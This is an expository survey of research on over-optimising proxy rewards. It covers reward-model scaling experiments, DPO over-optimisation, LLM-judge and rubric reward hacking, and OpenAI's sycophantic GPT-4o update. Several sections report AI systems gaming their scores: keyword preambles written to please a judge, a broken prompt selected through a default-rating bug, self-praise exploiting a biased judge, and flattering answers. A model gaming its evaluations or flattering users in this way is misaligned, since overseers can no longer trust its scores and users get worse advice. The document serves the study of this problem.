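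Fitting a second model to separate data doesn't necessarily correct the first model's errors. In another of the paper's examples, a person's expected outcome is $bx$ at either of two locations, A and B, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data cannot show whether $x$ matters everywhere or only there. Ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, splits the effect evenly between these two possibilities. It predicts $bx/2$ at A and $bx$ at B, so sending people with negative $x$ to A appears to help them. The predicted gain is about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero. A model fitted to new data splits the effect in the same way, so it also predicts the false gain.

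Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-evaluated the original assignments from the 2018 study, which several of them had worked on. Employment had been 33.7%, and the model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A combined method, which corrects the model's predictions with matching records, gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Some variants, including several that pooled small locations, had intervals entirely above zero.

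These estimates show no sign that the winner's curse produced the original result, though the widest intervals range from no gain to more than twice the reported gain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average and so understated the differences between locations. In the simulation, the same type of model produced large false gains. The two results are compatible, because the simulation tested whether the method can report a gain that doesn't exist, and its authors did not conclude that the real assignments were ineffective.

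### Policies judged inside a learned simulator

A developer can also train a model of the environment and test policies in that model. It predicts both the consequences of each action and the reward, and either prediction can be too favourable.

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five designs for learned models on seven simulated control tasks seen through a camera. The agents planned with the cross-entropy method, using the learned model to score candidate sequences of actions. In one experiment, each agent collected its own training data, and in another, every design learned from the same pooled data. On a walking task, the design that ranked fourth with its own data ranked first with the pooled data.

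Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculated that some model error can help by making unfamiliar states look attractive, so that the agent visits them and collects better data. They then trained the designs on low-reward states of a running task and tested their predictions on high-reward ones. The two designs that had performed best on the pooled data underestimated the high rewards. Another design extrapolated better to high rewards but had a task score of only 282, compared with about 502 for the best two, probably because its predictions were too optimistic. Overrating an unfamiliar state can be useful if the agent then goes there and corrects the model, but this correction doesn't happen when the simulator is used to make the final choice.

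Timor and colleagues separated the two sources of error. They compared a policy's total reward $J$ in the real environment with its total $\hat J$ in the simulator, where $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now:

$$|J - \hat J| \leq \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

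The largest errors in predicted rewards and next states are $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can respond to small changes. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = L_\pi = 1$ and $L_f = 0.5$, the bound multiplies reward errors by 10 and next-state errors by 180, because a wrong state leads to further wrong states. Halving $L_f$ reduces the multiplier on next-state errors to about 33. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in state has a larger $L_\pi$ and a looser bound, so the same simulator's errors might distort some candidates' scores more than others.

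The bound held in all 525 configurations the researchers tried, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. It shows which properties make a simulator unreliable but is too loose to predict the size of the error. In a separate synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward model's average error by about 89% but the next-state model's by only about 22%. A low average error may not be enough, because the bound depends on the largest errors and a policy chosen in the simulator may encounter them.

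### A prompt written in the judge's vocabulary

Prompt optimisation can select a policy that improves only on the score, as happened in production systems described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). In these systems, a language model checks contract clauses for violations and explains its verdicts. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the system kept versions that scored at least as well. Part of the score came from another language model, which judged whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's written reason.

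The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser produced a prompt that added a fixed preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Wahi's test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. But repeating an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case, so luck is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 percentage points. New cases graded by the same judge would probably have shown the same improvement. The separate measure of defect identification showed that the improvement was not real.

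An early prototype promoted a broken prompt, which a human audit caught. The task was to rate code from 1 to 5, as close as possible to reference ratings. One rewrite of the prompt replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder, so the model's replies no longer contained ratings, and the evaluation software silently entered a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the prototype selected the broken prompt.

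Wahi points out in the later paper on weights, selection and prompts that a misleading instruction in a persistent, shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers. People can at least read the instruction, although a short edit may change behaviour in ways they don't expect.

### Checking the winner

Sample splitting means choosing a policy on one part of the data and measuring it on another, so that the measurement doesn't include the luck that helped the policy get chosen. In one of Wahi's projects, a judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Some of that drop may come from the ratings, because people had rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model had rated the rest.

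Holding back half of the test cases leaves less data for each average, which raises its standard error by about 41%. Wahi's largest suite had 100 cases, with 19 held back for the final check. An optimised prompt gained 11.1 points on the other cases and 10.5 on those 19. In smaller suites, only four to eight cases were held back, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. Held-out cases also offer less protection the more they are used, because a developer who tests ten finalists on them and releases the best has made another selection.

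Splitting the data does not reduce systematic scorer error, so the final evaluator needs to have different errors. If two scorers' systematic errors are normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.6, the second scorer overrates the first one's choice by 60% as much as the first does, on average. Human judgements and real outcomes may share fewer errors with the scorer, but they cost more, so a developer can usually afford them only for a few finalists. Having few finalists also limits the effect of luck on the final choice. With three equally good candidates instead of 16, the winner is overrated by about half as much.

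Neither precaution helps if the evaluator is too noisy to confirm a real improvement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) therefore proposes choosing a policy by weighing its predicted gain against its expected z-score in the final test. The z-score is the gain divided by its standard error under inverse probability weighting.

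A new policy for treating two groups of patients might be expected to add 2 units of benefit in one group, with a standard error of 1, and 1 unit in the other, with a standard error of 3. Changing treatment for both groups gives a gain of 3 but a z-score of only 0.95. Changing it for only the first group gives a gain of 2 and a z-score of 2, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Moving everyone part of the way to the new policy wouldn't raise the z-score, because the gain and its standard error would shrink by the same proportion.

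Bastani and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial of 22 text messages, plus a control group, that encouraged pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They trained a model on about 475,000 patients and tested policies on another 203,000. The model predicted that giving each patient the message it rated best would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. Inverse probability weighting estimated the increase at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant, partly because only about one test patient in 22 had received the recommended message.

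The inference-aware policy also achieved about 3.5%, but the result was significant at the 95% level. It chose the message partly at random for about half of the patients, which kept it closer to the original trial. A more cautious version was significant at the 99% level but achieved only half of the improvement. The method requires records from a policy that assigned treatments at random with known or estimable probabilities. It also doesn't correct the model's optimism, since the predicted gains for the cautious policies were still far too high.

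## Experiments on over-optimising reward models

Theory shows that strong optimisation against an imperfect score can do harm, but the actual effect depends on the errors that real reward models make. Researchers test this by optimising against one reward model at several strengths and checking the results against a gold reward.

### People's judgements of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgement as their gold reward. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries, changing only the weight of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

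One of the over-optimised policies had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 nats for the project's final policies. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In other summaries, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair and an employee does the same with a replacement. The summaries still convey the gist of each post, but most end with a plea such as "pls halp".

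A simple test might have revealed part of this problem in advance. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't normally ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the irrelevant question 66% of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about 25% of the time. The over-optimised policy had trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it may have amplified the same preference.

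OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries in the dataset. Any policy with a higher predicted reward therefore scored above nearly all of the human-written summaries.

Over-optimisation also reduced quality when the reward was not learned. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-$n$ with up to 2,048 candidates, using either a reward model or ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE, so an imperfect reward model can still be a better target than the measure it replaces.

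Optimisation also made the summaries harder to judge. The larger reward model agreed with individual labellers about 70% of the time on summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained only to imitate human summaries, and 62% of the time after that policy had trained on human feedback. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the drop in the reward model's agreement with them doesn't by itself show that its scores had become less reliable.

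### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons as part of OpenAI's InstructGPT project. For the experiment, they defined true quality as the gold model's score.

The procedure had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
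2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response to which it gave the higher score.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of those labels. The rest served as a test set.
4. The researchers optimised against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

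To describe the gold score, they used the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{K}$, as the measure of distance. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The square root has a natural interpretation. With normally distributed scores and no errors, the ideal policy at a divergence of $K$ gains $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is proportional to $d$. The term $ad$ therefore has the shape of a gain from selection, and the term with $b$ subtracts a loss that grows faster.

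For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where its value is $a^2/4b$. At the peak, the loss cancels half of the first term. The table uses invented coefficients, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

| Distance $d$ | Divergence | Candidates | First term alone | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 147 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
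| 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 nats | 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The peak is broad, and anywhere from 147 to 22,000 candidates gives at least 96% of the maximum. A developer with this curve would lose little by stopping early and would use much less compute.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and declines more gradually than the best-of-$n$ curve. Its gold score returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-$n$. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but these either predicted less well or needed an extra constant.

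The researchers found both formulas by trying different curves on the data rather than deriving them from a theory, so the formulas might not hold for new data. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$, but not closely enough for accurate extrapolation.

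The same rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of score, including the written rubrics tested in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

### Larger proxies, larger policies and more labels

Larger proxies were more robust to over-optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Since the peak is at $e^{a/b-1}$, a smaller $b$ makes the peak higher and moves it further from the start. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The researchers could therefore predict the peak for one proxy from the results for others. They had, however, excluded two even smaller proxies that performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

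The amount of labelled data also mattered, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on new pairs to 0.686, four passes brought it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on new pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

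Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's flaws noticeably more. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes, the experiment can't rule out a trend. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the fitted curves might fail for models capable of it.

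### What the KL penalty did

The experiment gives little evidence that a KL penalty protects quality. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would have. It also produced a higher proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings, and they used no penalty in their other runs.

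Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, and also to cause the same harm. A real training run changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising either the proxy or the true reward. The objective does not explain the difference, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty earns more proxy reward than best-of-$n$ at equal divergence.

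When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found, using human judges, that best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too strict or too loose for another.

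### Two kinds of error in one curve

Gao and colleagues connect the two terms of their formulas to different kinds of error. Independent random noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers $a$. They attribute the decline, represented by $b$, mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helped.

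If that explanation is right, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy should help, because it makes the policy's current outputs familiar to the next proxy. The fitted formula gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one. If distances add up across rounds and every new proxy has the same $a$ and $b$, the final gold score is higher by

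$$b\,d \ln k$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and so does going from eight to sixteen, so each further round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern, in which retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In the formula, new rounds don't reduce the noise that lowers $a$. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

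### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality still rises and then falls.

DPO works by reversing the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If that policy is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, then any trained policy $\pi$ implies a reward of

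$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Training adjusts the policy so that this implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Let $m$ be the difference. The experiments compared three methods that use different losses:

| Method | Loss | Effect of a larger difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ | Always lowers the loss |
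| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - m)$ | Makes no difference once $m$ exceeds 1 |
| IPO | $(m - 1)^2$ | Raises the loss once $m$ exceeds 1 |

Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with three methods, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As $\beta$ fell and the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then declined with all three methods. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

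With a weak constraint, most runs reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The policy had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The researchers argue that this happens because comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B compare. It is lowest when they are equal, whether each has 50% or each has 1% and the third answer, which nobody judged, has 98%. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were absent from the data. The methods train on a fixed set of answers and never score what the policy has begun to produce, whereas in ordinary reinforcement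 learning the policy generates such answers during training and the reward model scores them.

Among models of the same size, the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no clear relationship with the win rate, so checking this accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Smaller models relied more on length, but models trained with a method designed to remove this bias still over-optimised, possibly more than those trained with the standard method.

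Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence $K$. A quadratic curve in $d = \sqrt{K}$, the form they found for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support $\sqrt{K}$ as the measure of distance, but they can't show which of the two formulas is correct.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

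Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of labelled data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

The rule follows from their ceiling on gains, given earlier, which combines two upper bounds. As before, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards.

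The divergence bound applies even to a policy with perfect knowledge of the rewards. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when one probability distribution moves $K$ nats from another. Here it implies that for every positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain} \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a maximum gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

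The data bound applies however far the policy moves. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the policy can choose among about $2pM$ relevant responses that people have compared. The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the mean. The exact argument gives a maximum gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$.

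In the earlier example, with $p$ at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, a policy needs at least 8.7 nats of divergence to reach the ceiling of $4.2\sigma$. With 600 comparisons, the data bound is about $2.3\sigma$, and reaching it takes at least 2.6 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-34.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can come close to these limits. One way is to compare every pair in a small set of responses. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses completely. When both the budget and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the gain from this scheme is at least about 71% of the upper bound. The result also holds when the labels are noisy, although the gain approaches the limit more slowly.

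They advise letting the divergence budget grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget could rise by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means about ten times as many candidates. A smaller increase would waste some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

### Testing the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates, or about 8 nats, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score over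 all $n$.

For each of four functions of $M$, the researchers fitted the peaks with a constant plus a multiple of that function. The table gives the share of the variation that each function explained ($R^2$) in four of the ten settings. "Tilting" means weighting the sampled responses exponentially, as an ideal KL penalty would, instead of picking the best one.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
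|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two are statistically indistinguishable with noiseless labels, and $\ln M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels. For both larger proxies, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with noiseless labels.

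The two functions are hard to tell apart because they are almost linearly related over this range. They would differ more with larger datasets. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if the gain follows $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and 74% if it follows $\ln M$. On either curve, additional labels add little improvement. Under $\sqrt{\ln M}$, the first 600 extra comparisons account for 13% of the improvement over the whole range, and the last 150,000 for about 10%.

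The rule held up even though the gold scores did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. On all four prompts the researchers examined in detail, low scores extended further from the average than high ones. Noisy labels weakened the fit only a little, although a third of them differed from the noiseless ones.

Some features of the design limit what the fits show. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons for each, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also chose the best $n$ on the same 128 prompts used to measure the peak, which makes the peaks slightly too high. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice on setting the budget. The researchers suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

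### What a gold model can show about people

With a gold model, researchers can measure exactly how a proxy diverges from the source of its labels. They can score millions of outputs, repeat the experiment with different proxies and attribute any gap to the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model. Using human judges to score 60,000 candidates per prompt would have been too expensive.

A gold-model experiment can't show how far the labels themselves differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The reward model may have predicted the judges' choices correctly, but the judges were mistaken. That kind of mistake can't occur in a gold-model experiment, because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as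 good.

A gold model also has flaws. In one example, Gao and colleagues asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. With ten candidates, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would prefer the sponge. Scores on a single question are too erratic to show a trend, but the example shows that an output can score well on the gold model without being the best answer.

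The resulting bias could go in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy have similar designs and training text, they may share errors, and the experiment would then miss some harm that people would notice. This could have happened in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where both models came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different developers. On the other hand, strong optimisation produces unusual outputs, and a gold model may underrate some that people would like.

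Human disagreement is also more complicated than the noise in these experiments. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels. Aouad and colleagues added random errors, which were more likely when two responses had similar scores. Neither experiment included a preference shared by most annotators, such as a liking for overconfident answers, which would not cancel out as labels accumulate.

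Stiennon and colleagues' results therefore remain important because they show that people, not just models, eventually see quality fall. But they cover only one task and don't establish that human preferences follow either of Gao and colleagues' formulas. The paid labellers also weren't the system's intended users. Lambert asks how far a developer should optimise for contractors' preferences when users may want something else. One possible remedy is to learn from what users do, such as closing a tab or asking for another answer, but he warns that such a reward, being more specific, may be easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

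### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier is an example from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on user ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

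A modest change in the weights of a combined reward can reverse which answers it favours. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a candid one, while user ratings score it 0.8 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.24. If its share falls to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.02, and training makes flattering answers more common. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's post gives no weights.

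OpenAI went ahead with the release because it gave more weight to the favourable results of a small user trial than to its expert testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The trial therefore shared a weakness with the new reward, because both relied on people's immediate reactions. A larger trial would have measured those reactions more precisely but would not have shown whether the advice was good for the people who received it. The synthetic experiments avoid this difficulty only because the gold model defines what counts as good.

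The episode is weaker evidence about the causes of over-optimisation than the controlled experiments. OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The post also has no measurements showing that quality rose and then fell as training continued. The sycophancy could have come from giving the wrong signals too much weight, in which case the model might have become worse from the start of training.

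OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

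## Experiments with language-model judges and rubrics

A developer can use an existing language model's judgements of the policy's answers as the reward, instead of training a reward model. This requires no new human comparisons, and the judge can grade tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Its judgements are still a proxy reward, and several experiments from 2026 tracked what happens when a policy optimises against them.

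### How a rubric becomes a reward

The simplest judge reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The reward can be the share of "yes" votes over several samples, or a number calculated from the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

For open-ended questions, developers often add a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

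$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 0.8.

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because people can read it, but its criteria can be poor measures of quality. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. The rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses each of two technical names for the condition. A policy can learn to meet such criteria without giving better advice.

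### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can gain undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the judge. Three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

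Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, and the strong judge about 5%. During training, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

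The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They credited criteria that the answer met only in part, treated implied points as stated, and accepted statements that were on the right topic but made the wrong claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

Gaps in the rubric did harm even with the strong judge. When the frontier models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

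About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judge bias under controlled conditions by adding known biases to a judge. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 but self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were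 slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise was less common in them. Ordinary learning therefore spread the words before the policy began to exploit them, which is consistent with the earlier covariance formula. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without a bonus.

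### Gold scores under a fixed rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tracked proxy and gold scores during GRPO training of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training used 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The stronger judge supplied the gold score, but it cost about 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

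In the medical setting, both scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science setting, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

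A judge that is too generous by a fixed amount would not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so it can't explain these curves. The gold judge's errors might change as the answers change, but the repetitive answers suggest that quality really did decline.

A developer without a gold judge may still be able to detect the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the highest score given by the frontier models. The training judge's score could not be used to detect the peak, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

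### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tackles the problem by removing a new random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge still grades every criterion, but only the remaining ones, always at least three, count towards the reward. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset because GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Dropout adds noise to the rewards, mostly for answers that depend on a single criterion, but it doesn't reduce the average incentive to exploit one criterion relative to the others. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, every answer's average lead over its group is multiplied by $1-f$, and GRPO's normalisation largely cancels this factor. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. At $f = 0.5$,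 both leads average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second only 0.16. The researchers' intuition is that noisy rewards slow the learning of single-criterion tricks more than the learning of broad improvements, but they don't claim to have established this mechanism.

The table shows gold scores in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and setting | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
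|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
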